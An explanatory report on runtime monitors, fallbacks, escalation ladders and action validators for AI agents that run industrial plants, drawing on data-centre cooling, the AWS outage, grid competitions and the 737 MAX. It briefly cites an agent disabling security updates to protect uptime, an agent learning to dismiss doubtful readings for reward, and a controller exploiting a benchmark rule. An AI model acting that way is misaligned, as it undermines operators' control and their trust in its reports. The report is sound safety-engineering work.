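A handover is easier if it starts before the process is in trouble. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simpler trusted one. The combination is meant to keep the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). A monitor switches to the trusted controller when the process approaches a limit.

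The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller before the process reaches its limit, because the controller needs time to halt a rise. Suppose the safety instrumented system stops the compressor at 9.0 bar and the pressure can rise by at most 0.02 bar a second. The monitor checks the pressure every ten seconds, and the trusted controller needs 30 seconds to halt a rise. In the worst case, the pressure rises 0.2 bar before the next check and another 0.6 bar before the controller halts it, so the monitor has to switch at 8.2 bar. With a controller that needed only 15 seconds, the agent could stay in control up to 8.5 bar. With an operator who needed five minutes, the pressure could rise by 6.2 bar, and the switch would have to come at 2.8 bar. The plant normally runs at 7 bar, so manual operation can't be the fallback in a fast process like this.

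A better fallback therefore gives the agent more freedom. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) use this by choosing among several trusted controllers according to the situation. Their switching software, written for mobile robots, needed 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so the decision itself takes almost no time.

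In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and the monitor handled the AI's unsafe behaviour in both. For the pendulum, they could calculate the states from which the trusted controller would recover. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so they set limits on measures such as its speed and its distance from obstacles. Most plants are probably too complicated as well. Engineers can find workable limits by testing, but these are not formal guarantees, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

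Nesti and colleagues also warn that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable. A common remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the AI than for leaving it. The hotel system is designed to remove the AI when 60% of its measured results violate the limits, but to give it control only when the predicted violation rate is below 40%, unless an operator decides otherwise.

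The two controllers should also differ enough not to fail together. *GURU* (2026), which extends Simplex from one control loop to a hierarchy of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main worry is a software fault present in every identical copy. Last month's version of the agent is therefore a poor choice for the trusted controller. The design can also fail if the monitor and both controllers rely on the same misplaced pressure sensor. A monitor that checks only for hazards, like the safety instrumented system, misses mistakes that cost money but create no hazard.

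### Google's cooling control and its successors

Google had combined many of these safeguards by 2018. In 2016, it introduced an AI that recommended ways to cool its data centres more efficiently, but operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. Google then let the AI control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose the actions that should use the least energy.

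*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safeguards. Four prevented or detected bad commands: the AI discarded actions it was unsure of, the local control system checked each command again, the software continuously monitored the safety limits, and the cloud-based AI stayed in constant contact with the site. The other four concerned removing the AI from control. Operators could override it at any time, a violation triggered an automatic switch to a neutral state, the transfer was gradual, and conventional rules were available as a backup.

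The energy savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao don't say how often the conventional rules had to take over, which would be the most useful figure for anyone designing a fallback.

Eight years later, there is still little public evidence of similar systems in routine use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the DeepMind and Trane trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in full-scale data centres as still at an early stage, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with algorithm development.

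Developers now often plan a period in "shadow mode", in which the AI computes commands that nobody carries out. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, places this stage before limited, supervised control of less critical equipment. As of November 2026, the hotel AI was running in shadow mode on 104 cooling units. Ali and colleagues concluded from 60 days of replayed data that it was fit to take control, but that only a live trial could show whether it would outperform the existing system. On the public record, the chemical and oil plants at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki have gone further toward live AI control than most cooling systems.

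### When staff have to disable the automation

In October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, had to take over from faulty automation during a major outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the recovery in unusual detail, though no AI agent was involved.

The outage began with a late command. Many other AWS services depend on the DynamoDB database. One program plans the database's entries in DNS, the internet's address book, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but was then badly delayed. In the meantime, another copy applied a newer plan, which the delayed copy then overwrote with its old one. The other copy then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the database in the region and left the automation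 unable to repair the damage.

That was at 11:48 PM. Engineers found the cause within an hour, but some of their internal tools had also failed and weren't working again until 1:15 AM. They finished restoring the addresses at 2:25 AM. The system that manages AWS's servers then collapsed under its backlog. Engineers had no established procedure for recovering it, so they tried several remedies before slowing the incoming work and restarting selected machines.

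Later that morning, automatic health checks began failing on healthy equipment because its network settings hadn't arrived yet, so the automation took working capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover, the safety mechanism that was making these false stops. This brought the capacity back and ended the connection errors. They switched the failover on again at 2:09 PM, about four and a half hours later.

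Another fallback failed at AWS's support site. The site moved to a different region as designed, and it could bypass an account system that didn't respond. But the system responded with wrong data, so the site locked out legitimate customers. A plant that removes its agent only when the agent stops responding is similarly unprotected against an agent that keeps responding with wrong output.

AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. It planned to improve its limits on incoming work and regularly test the recovery process, which had lacked a set procedure. The summary describes these changes as work in progress, so it isn't evidence that they succeed. Still, a limit on removals would suit a plant. For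 example, a factory with ten compressors could let its agent stop only one an hour and enforce the limit in software that the agent can't change.

### Keeping manual operation usable

AWS's engineers could repair the addresses by hand because they knew how the system worked. Operators who have left a column to an agent for several years may no longer know their system as well. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It offers no measurements, and the public accounts of Yokkaichi and Kawasaki don't cover how well operators there still manage by hand.

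An operator who sets a valve every day learns how far to move it when the weather turns cold and how long the level takes to respond. Without practice, this skill probably fades sooner than knowledge of the written procedure, which anyone can look up. Operators hired after the agent arrived may never have learned it. An operator may also take over a plant in an unfamiliar state, because the agent ran the process differently. The cooling AI, for example, chose colder water for the cooling towers than the old rules would have.

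A drill shows whether manual operation still works. The plant switches off the agent and everything that depends on it, including its forecasts and its ranking of alarms, first on a simulator and later on real equipment during a quiet period. CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, and a drill is a good time to practise this. Every shift should take part, because the most experienced operator's result is little evidence of how a night shift of recent hires would perform.

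The main result is how long a shift takes to steady the process within its limits. If the air tank can supply the packing lines for 10 minutes and a shift needs 25 minutes to stabilise the pressure, that shift can't use manual operation as a fallback. The plant then needs more training, a conventional controller or an orderly shutdown.

Conventional controllers also need to be run regularly. In the cooling trials, the AI and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days so that researchers could compare them fairly. The fallback was therefore in use every other day for three months, and any fault in it would have shown up quickly.

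### Does a full fallback cost too much?

A plant that maintains its old controller, trains its staff for manual work and keeps its agent within narrow limits is paying for two ways of running the same equipment, so a finance director could reasonably ask how much money the agent still saves.

An agent that saves energy or materials probably keeps most of that saving when a fallback stays in place. The cooling AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other with the old controller still in place, and engineers had tuned that controller before the comparison. These figures leave out the cost of building and supervising the AI, and each trial lasted only three months, but they show that having a fallback doesn't by itself cancel the saving. The narrow limits do reduce it somewhat, as Google acknowledged.

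The objection is much stronger if the agent is supposed to save wages. Covering one operator's post around the clock takes about five people. At an assumed $90,000 a year each, they cost $450,000 a year, and a company that keeps all five as its manual fallback saves none of that money.

If the agent rarely fails, stopping the plant may be enough, and cheaper than maintaining a conventional controller as a fallback. Suppose that maintaining and testing the controller costs the hypothetical plant $60,000 a year and each stop costs $80,000. The controller pays for itself if it prevents one stop a year. But if the agent fails only once every two years, stopping the plant each time costs less, an average of $40,000 a year. This works only if the plant can stop and restart safely. If stopping is dangerous, the company has to pay for a fallback that keeps the process running, or do without the agent.

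## When should the agent act alone, ask a person, or stop?

Suppose a compressor's vibration starts to rise. The agent can let the machine run, stop it, or ask a person. The best choice depends on how likely a real fault is, what a stop would cost at that moment, and how soon a person can answer. Plant staff have to settle most of this beforehand, because a bearing may fail before they can discuss it.

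Government guides give general principles, and competitions on simulated power grids have tested whether agents can warn people in time. Neither shows how often an agent in a working factory asks for help, or whether it asks at the right times. The plant's figures, limits and deadlines below are invented.

### Sorting actions beforehand

ASD's ACSC advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. In a plant, impact is the harm a wrong action would do, likelihood is how often the agent gets that kind of action wrong, and reversibility is whether anyone could undo the action.

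| Action | Harm if wrong | Chance of error | Can anyone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two of tomorrow's jobs | Small | Moderate | Yes, until one starts | Agent acts and logs it |
| Lower the air pressure by 0.1 bar | Small | Low | Yes, within minutes | Agent acts, up to 0.3 bar a shift |
| Order a bearing | Moderate | Moderate | For a fee, once accepted | Software holds the order for two hours |
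| Stop the compressor | Large | High | Only by a full restart | Depends on the odds and the cost |
| Restart the compressor | Possible injury | Low | No | A person always decides |

Companies often reduce such a table to one score by rating impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying them, which can hide the worst cases. A needless order of jars (impact 1, likelihood 5) would get the same score as a restart while a technician has a hand in the machine (impact 5, likelihood 1). An action that could injure someone should require a person's approval, no matter how rarely the agent gets it wrong.

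The pressure limit covers a whole shift because small changes add up. Ten cuts of 0.1 bar, each too small to need approval, would lower the pressure by 1 bar.

Panigrahi (2026), an executive at an industrial software company, argues in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* that operators who have to approve every reorder soon approve by reflex. Instead of universal approval, Panigrahi proposes three zones. The agent proceeds with familiar, low-risk actions, pauses for a quick confirmation when the risk is moderate, and waits for a full review when the risk or novelty is high. The Australian Government's technical standard for AI, written for its own agencies, also reserves human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions. It requires documented escalation pathways and a person accountable for the agents' decisions.

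ASD's ACSC adds that people, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. An agent that is wrong about the compressor, for example because of a misplaced temperature sensor, may well also be wrong about whether it needs help. An agent's goal can also distort its judgement. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. An agent rewarded for running hours could similarly learn to treat doubtful vibration readings as routine.

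A threshold chosen by people doesn't fully solve this, because the agent still supplies the probability that the software compares with the threshold. Some triggers should therefore not depend on the agent's estimate, such as a missing reading, two sensors that disagree, or a product the plant has never made before. Ordinary software that the agent can't change should apply these triggers, alongside the automatic checks on each command.

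### What is it worth to ask?

Let p be the probability that the compressor's fault is real. Letting the machine run costs $600,000 if it fails and nothing if it doesn't, so the average cost is $600,000p. Stopping it costs $80,000 whether or not the fault is real. If the agent has nobody to ask, it should stop the machine once p exceeds 80,000/600,000, or about 13%.

Now suppose that asking costs $2,000 for a reviewer's time and a quick inspection, and that the reviewer is right 90% of the time. If the fault is real, the reviewer stops the compressor nine times out of ten, and the average cost is 0.9 × 80,000 + 0.1 × 600,000 = $132,000. If the machine is healthy, the reviewer stops it needlessly one time in ten, at an average cost of $8,000. The total is:

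Cost of asking = 2,000 + 132,000p + 8,000(1 − p) = 10,000 + 124,000p

Asking costs less than running ($600,000p) when p is above about 2%, and less than stopping ($80,000) when p is below about 56%, so it is the cheapest choice between those values. At p = 20%, for example, running costs $120,000 on average, stopping costs $80,000 and asking costs $34,800.

If the reviewer is right 70% of the time, the cost of asking rises to 26,000 + 212,000p, and the band shrinks to between about 7% and 25%. The band disappears when the reviewer is right about 51% of the time.

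In the earlier example, the agent stopped the compressor 59 times, and nine of those stops were for real faults. Each alarm therefore had about a 15% chance of being real, which is well inside the band for either reviewer. If the agent had asked each time, the total cost would have fallen from $5.32 million to $2.31 million with the better reviewer and $4.04 million with the worse one. Asking even the worse reviewer would have saved money because most of the agent's alarms were false.

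The most serious omission is that the compressor may fail while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose half of real faults turn into breakdowns before the reviewer replies. A real fault then costs $366,000 on average after the agent asks, up from $132,000. The band in which asking is cheapest narrows to 4%–20%. If more than about 86% of real faults led to a breakdown during the wait, asking would never be the cheapest choice.

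The cost of stopping also varies during the day.

| Situation | Let it run below | Ask between | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running, reviewer right 90% of the time | 2% | 2% and 56% | 56% |
| Normal running, reviewer right 70% of the time | 7% | 7% and 25% | 25% |
| Half of real faults cause a breakdown during the wait | 4% | 4% and 20% | 20% |
| Lines already idle, so a stop costs $10,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% and 10% | 10% |
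| Batch in progress, so a stop costs $300,000 | 11% | 11% and 89% | 89% |

The last three rows assume the better reviewer. All five rows assume that the agent's probabilities are accurate and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. A reviewer who looks only at the same misplaced sensor will probably repeat the agent's error. The table includes only monetary costs, and it leaves out cheaper options, such as running the compressor at lower load or stopping it when the current batch ends. If a failure could injure someone, the plant should set a separate limit for that risk instead of assigning injury a dollar value in the formula.

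### When stopping is the dangerous choice

ASD's ACSC recommends that agents by default "stop and escalate issues to human reviewers in uncertain scenarios". In an office system, stopping is usually harmless; an email, for example, just goes unsent. In a plant, "stop" can mean that the agent stops giving commands, which leaves a compressor running at its last setpoint, or that it shuts the compressor down, which is a new operation with its own hazards.

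Some chemical reactions keep releasing heat after the feed stops. An agent that shut down the cooling pump because of one odd reading would remove the main protection against overheating. Compressed air often moves control valves as well as packing machinery. If the plant's compressor supplied such valves, stopping it would move each valve to the position it takes without air, including valves on equipment that the agent doesn't monitor.

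Restarting equipment can be dangerous. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 happened while staff were restarting a unit. If an agent stops a process like that by mistake, it exposes people to the risk of an unnecessary restart.

Whether a stop is safe depends on what the line is doing at the time. According to Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, a stop that is harmless while staff are switching a line to another product can be a disaster in the middle of a time-sensitive process. Leonor Marques of Critical Manufacturing, which sells production-management software, told the magazine that sensor values alone don't show which product is being made or how the equipment is configured. An agent that reads only vibration and temperature therefore lacks the information to determine which row of the table applies.

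The plant therefore needs a written default for each production state. For the compressor, the default might be to stop immediately during a changeover but, during a batch, to run at reduced load until the batch ends. If the air also moves valves, the default might be to start a standby compressor before stopping the first one. If engineers can't identify a safe default for a state, the agent shouldn't have permission to stop the equipment in that state.

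### An escalation ladder for the compressor

An escalation ladder lists who decides as the risk or uncertainty rises. Guidance from ASD's ACSC and the Australian Government calls for escalation but sets no time limits, so each plant has to work out its own. For example, if engineers believe a failing bearing will last at least 45 minutes after the first alarm, and a controlled stop takes 15 minutes, there are 30 minutes for a decision.

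| Who decides | Trigger | Information sent | Time limit | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chance of a fault below 2% or above 56% | Log entry, plus a message to the operator before any stop | Seconds | Conventional controller takes over if the agent fails to respond |
| Operator | Chance between 2% and 56% | Vibration and temperature trends, the estimate, the cost of each choice, the deadline | 5 minutes | Question goes to the shift supervisor |
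| Shift supervisor | Operator is unsure or doesn't answer | The same, plus the operator's observations, the state of both lines and the orders due | 10 minutes | Question goes to the process engineer |
| Process engineer on call | Sensors disagree, the pattern is new, or the supervisor is unsure or doesn't answer | Raw readings, recent repairs, outcomes of similar alarms | 15 minutes | Run if the chance is below 13%, otherwise make a controlled stop |
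| Plant manager | Engineer has confirmed a fault, but somebody wants to finish an urgent order first | Engineer's estimate of the time left, the order's value, any danger to people | Set by the engineer | Controlled stop |

The time limits for the operator, supervisor and engineer add up to the 30 minutes available. If they added up to more, the escalation ladder could seem cautious and the answer could still arrive after the bearing had failed. A question that goes straight to the engineer has the same overall deadline. For a machine that could fail within ten minutes, the plant would have to shorten the ladder to one person or let the agent decide.

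The engineer's default comes from the calculation. If nobody answers, the choice is between running and stopping, based on the 13% break-even point. That point falls to about 2% during a changeover and rises to 50% with a batch in progress. These defaults apply only where the plant has approved a controlled stop as safe.

If three people in a row fail to answer an alert, the message has quite possibly not arrived, because three people seldom all ignore one. The software should request an acknowledgement from each recipient and sound an alarm in the control room if it gets none. The plant should also test the escalation ladder at night and at weekends, when the engineer may be an hour away.

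The message should be short enough to read in a minute but give the operator something to check, which a bare request to approve a stop does not. For example, it could report that vibration has risen by 40% since noon while the temperature is normal, that the agent estimates a 20% chance of a fault, and that line 2 will finish its batch at 14:20. It should also state the default action and when it takes effect.

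The operator can switch off the agent or order a controlled stop without going up the escalation ladder. If the Yokkaichi operators had had a written rule like this, they would not have needed to make their phone calls. Nobody on the ladder, including the plant manager, can overrule the safety instrumented system.

### Can an agent tell when it needs help?

The ladder works only if the agent raises the alarm early enough. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has tested this in its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an edition in which agents had to warn an imaginary operator before they lost control.

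The agents ran a simulated grid through 24 one-week scenarios in five-minute steps. They could reroute power at little cost or pay to change the output of power stations. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. An overloaded line would switch off automatically after a while, which could overload others. A scenario ended in failure if any demand went unmet.

An agent could raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and regained 1.5 units a day, and an agent that had used up its budget couldn't raise an alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues considered 35 minutes ideal because an operator needs time to study the problem. By that standard, the five minutes in the compressor ladder are enough to confirm a familiar fault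 but not to investigate a new one, so unfamiliar patterns go straight to the engineer.

The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of running the grid the other 70%. An agent got 100 alarm points for avoiding a blackout. If it gave a valid warning but failed to avoid the blackout, it got up to 100 points, depending on the timing, minus a third if it named the wrong area. It lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid warning.

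The competition had 100 participants, and the two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. In the winner's other three failures, the last alarm came only ten minutes before the blackout, often because the agent could not prevent a blackout for longer after the loss of a major line. Only one of the nine valid warnings earned the full 100 points, and the scores suggest that the other eight named the wrong area.

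The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day, or about 80 alarms for eight blackouts over the roughly 130 simulated days it kept the grid running. Some of the alarms that weren't followed by a blackout may have been reasonable, since the agent sometimes recovered from real danger, but an operator would have had to look into all of them. Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

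The winning agent searched up to four steps ahead for a sequence of actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up relied more on fixed rules, such as checking whether a line was overloaded, and had too little budget to raise an alarm 10% of the time, against 1.5% for the winner. According to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), the third-placed team also based its alarms on a search of possible futures.

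Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules on two of their own agents, in 24 scenarios that both agents always failed. A rule that reported overloads after a line was lost gave a valid warning in 14 scenarios for an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for an agent that tried to fix problems. Adding a simulation of another line failing raised these numbers to 21 and 13. The more capable agent was harder to predict because it solved the obvious problems itself, so its remaining failures had more complicated causes. For the same reason, a plant's old alarm limits may work poorly when it replaces a simple controller with an agent.

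The 2023 competition changed the task by requiring agents to raise an alert when they might not cope with a line failure in the next hour. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), by the winner, Artelys, gives the top three alert scores as 61.13, 48.97 and 46.55. The alerts decided the contest, because the runner-up scored slightly better on operating the grid and much better on using renewable energy but still lost overall, 64.11 to 64.96.

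A separate model can also predict an agent's failures, so the agent doesn't have to judge itself. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna (2024) studied about 40,000 data points from the failures of three grid agents. The best model predicted failures with 82% accuracy and whether the grid would survive with 87% accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show how useful the alarms would be. In the compressor example, a model that always reported a healthy machine would be right in 1,000 of 1,010 checks but would never prevent a failure.

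The 2026 successor gave no credit for warnings. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a score based 80% on operating costs and 20% on the use of renewable energy. The paper's controller completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios, but the score did not measure whether anyone could have been warned before the other 19 failed. The controller also benefited from a benchmark rule: the simulated opponent cancels an attack on a region where one of its target lines is already out, so the controller kept certain lines disconnected. In 764 of the team's own test runs, this raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706, but it would not stop a storm from damaging other lines.

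Work on warnings continues in AI4REALNET, the European research project behind that competition. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, lists failure prediction and measures of uncertainty among the alarm functions of the project's open-source grid assistant. Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* mentions alerts that warn when poor data prevent full autonomy. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes 12 test scenarios and a way to measure operators' workload and trust. None of these sources gives results from operators.

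No person answered the alarms in the 2021 competition, so it tested the agents' warnings but not the handover to a person. The attention budget is still useful for a factory. If the compressor agent checked the machine every hour, its 59 alarms in 1,010 checks would come to 1.4 a day, just under the competition's allowance of 1.5. Twenty such machines would produce 28 alarms a day. If more came, the factory should still let them through, because one of them might be real, and treat the excess as a sign that the agent needs narrower permissions or better thresholds.

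### Who should own the thresholds?

Panigrahi argues that operations, the department that runs the process, should own the thresholds. A supplier wants settings that suit many customers, and IT cares most about uptime and security. Neither knows what a needless question or a missed fault costs on a particular line. The compressor example supports this, because the threshold for stopping the machine without asking rises from 10% during a changeover to 89% mid-batch, and the supplier can't know which costs apply.

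But a production manager whose bonus depends on output may be tempted to raise the threshold until the agent hardly ever interrupts. Dayan Rodriguez, who heads Microsoft's manufacturing business, told Manufacturing Today that governance should involve several departments, because engineers can recognise when a plausible action would be unsafe. A group can leave nobody responsible, so the magazine recommends a named business owner for each type of decision. ASD's ACSC assigns the choice to "system designers or operators", meaning organisations that build or run AI systems, so a supplier could make it.

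One operations manager should probably be responsible for the thresholds, within limits set by safety engineers. The manager could make the agent more cautious but couldn't loosen those limits. IT would enforce the settings and record every change, and the supplier would provide evidence of how accurate the agent's estimates are.

An update from the supplier can change when the agent stops equipment, even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the old version reported a 20% chance of a fault and the new version reports 10% for the same readings. The new figure is below the 13% threshold, so if nobody answers, the compressor keeps running where it would previously have stopped. The contract should require the supplier to announce such updates, and the owner should test each one on recorded data before approving it.

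Panigrahi suggests that manufacturers track how often the agent escalates, how long people take to resolve each case, and whether the cases it marks as uncertain are the ones that needed correction. The owner can use these figures to give the agent more or less freedom, separately for each type of decision, because a good record on scheduling doesn't show that the agent can judge the condition of a bearing. Manufacturing Today also recommends automatically reducing the agent's authority when data quality, production conditions or the model's behaviour change. Operators on shift need to know when that happens, because the agent will start sending them decisions it used to make alone.

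## How are the agent's decisions checked against sensors and plant models?

The thresholds for acting, asking and stopping work only if the readings behind them are right. If the compressor's temperature sensor reads six degrees high, the agent can follow every rule and still stop a healthy machine. To guard against this, a plant can check the readings before the agent uses them and the agent's proposed action before it reaches the equipment. The evidence on checking readings comes mainly from conventional automation, including two air crashes. The experiments on checking proposed actions used LLM agents, but only in simulated plants. The compressor figures are again invented.

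### Is the reading plausible?

The simplest checks compare a reading with what is physically possible. Suppose the compressor's bearing normally runs at 70°C. A range check rejects a reading of −200°C, which probably means a broken wire. A rate check rejects a jump from 70°C to 95°C in one second, because a heavy steel bearing can't warm up that fast. Software should also flag a reading that stays exactly the same for an hour. Real measurements fluctuate slightly, so the sensor or its network connection has probably frozen.

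The misplaced sensor passes all these checks. It reads 76°C when the bearing is at 70°C, but 76°C is an ordinary temperature, and the reading rises and falls much as the true temperature does. Detecting the error requires information from another source.

The obvious way to check a bearing's temperature sensor is to compare it with a second sensor on the same bearing. If the two normally agree to within two degrees, a lasting gap of six means that one of them is wrong, although it doesn't show which. A tolerance of ten degrees would miss that gap, and with a tolerance of half a degree, ordinary noise would trigger the check every day.

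A physical balance compares measurements of different quantities that must add up. All the air that leaves the compressor must go to the packing lines, collect in the tank or leak. Suppose the compressor's flow meter reads 30 kg a minute and the meters on the two lines add up to 24. If the other 6 kg were collecting in a 10-cubic-metre tank, its pressure would rise by about 0.5 bar a minute. If the pressure is steady, either air is leaking or one of the meters is wrong. The balance needs no duplicate sensors, but somebody still has to find the cause.

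Software can also learn from past data how a plant's measurements normally move together. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes such a monitor, built from 3,040 samples of normal operation in a simulated chemical plant. When a pressure sensor was made to read falsely, the monitor confirmed a fault within a minute because the reading no longer fitted the other measurements. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm a fault when a vent valve failed slowly. Identifying the fault was harder, and a simple diagnostic program ranked a real fault first in only 14 of 20 test scenarios. Some of its mistakes involved a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor, which look alike at first. Even a good monitor may therefore leave staff unsure whether the equipment or the sensor has failed.

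### Two out of three

With three sensors, a plant can take a vote, and one wrong sensor loses. Suppose each sensor has a probability of 0.01 of reading falsely high at any one check, and the software stops the compressor only if at least two read high. There are three ways for exactly two sensors to be wrong and one way for all three. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of a false stop is:

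3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The rule for combining sensors matters more than the number of sensors. The table assumes that each sensor also has a 0.01 probability of missing a real fault.

| Arrangement | Chance of a false stop | Chance of missing a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two sensors, either can order a stop | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
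| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Adding a second sensor makes either a missed shutdown or a false shutdown less likely, but makes the other more likely. A majority vote among three sensors makes both less likely than with a single sensor, which is why safety instrumented systems often use it.

The sum depends heavily on the word "independently". One technician may fit all three sensors too close to the motor, or calibrate them against the same faulty reference. They may share a power supply, or a software update may convert all their readings wrongly. Suppose a tenth of the false readings have a cause like this, which strikes all three sensors together. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.001, and each sensor still fails on its own with probability 0.009:

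0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

With the shared cause, the vote is wrong about four times as often as it would be with independent sensors, and the shared cause accounts for roughly 80% of its errors. In 1,000 checks of a healthy compressor, a single sensor would cause ten false stops, costing $800,000 in total. The vote would reduce that to an average of $24,000 if the sensors were independent, and to $99,000 with the shared cause. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would make them all wrong together. A three-out-of-five vote would still be wrong with a probability of about 0.0010.

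A different kind of measurement helps more. Vibration, motor current and metal particles in the oil can all indicate a bearing's condition, and a badly placed temperature sensor affects none of them.

Any check on the agent likewise adds little if it relies on the agent's own data and bad data are the main problem. In the earlier example, the agent made 50 false stops. Suppose misleading readings caused 40 of them and poor judgement caused the other ten. A validator using the same readings might prevent those ten, but even sound reasoning would give it no grounds to reject the other 40.

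### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. All 346 people aboard died, Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reports. In both cases, a conventional automatic function (not an AI) had acted on false data from a single sensor.

The function, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to act when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), describes how one bad sensor could set off a series of commands. Pilots could counter MCAS with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever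 its position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the control surface they normally use to raise the nose.

The aircraft already had two angle-of-attack sensors. An alert was supposed to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. On the Indonesian aircraft, the faulty sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Nobody noticed the error during the repair, and investigators could not establish that anyone had properly tested the sensor after installing it. Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including the decision to make MCAS rely on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

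Boeing's redesign compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS ignores them if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*. Boeing also limited MCAS in case the comparison misses an error. After acting on a high reading, MCAS can't act again until the angle has returned to a low value. It must also stop moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. A separate monitor shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands from the flight computers. The disagreement alert is now standard, and the sensor's repair manual requires a final independent check.

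Two sensors are enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. If the sensors disagree, the software can leave MCAS off without determining which one is right. An agent that runs a cooling pump would need a third source of information or a fallback that keeps the pump running.

The limit on repeated action would suit the compressor agent. After one stop, the software could block another for the same reason until somebody had inspected the bearing, so the misplaced sensor would cause one false stop instead of five. The limit might also block a stop for a real fault the next day, so the blocked request should go straight to the operator.

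The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Similarly, an operator's ability to override the agent in a plant is a poor reason to give the agent unlimited authority.

### Rules, simulations and a second model

An agent can still make a bad decision when its readings are correct, so a validator checks the proposed action itself. Engineers have three main ways to build this validator.

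Fixed rules require the fewest resources to check. Ordinary software confirms that the valve exists, that the new setpoint is within its permitted range and that the agent has followed the required procedure. In their tutorial on LLM agents for faulty plants, Vyas and colleagues point out that such checks use almost no resources but do not account for how the process will respond. For example, a temperature target may be within the permitted range but impossible to reach because the cooling valve is already fully open.

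A digital twin, which is a simulation that starts from the plant's present state, can find that problem. The software runs the twin forward with the agent's action and rejects the action if, for example, the pressure crosses a limit. This check takes longer, and its result is only as accurate as the model. A twin that doesn't model a particular leak can't show what an action will do while the plant has that leak.

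A second language model can also act as a judge, reading the proposal and a description of the plant and then approving or rejecting the proposal. A judge is easy to set up because nobody has to write rules or build a simulation. But it does no calculations, and it may well make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both are the same model.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, organise the rules and the simulation into five gates. The agent submits a structured record with each proposed action, and the software checks in turn that:

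- the record is complete and refers to things that exist in the plant
- the evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state
- the record addresses the hazard that matters
- the agent has the authority to act and has followed the procedure
- the predicted physical consequences are acceptable

An action that fails any gate gets no score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for missing authority. The rules also set how far ahead the simulation must run, so an agent can't choose a period too short to include the harm.

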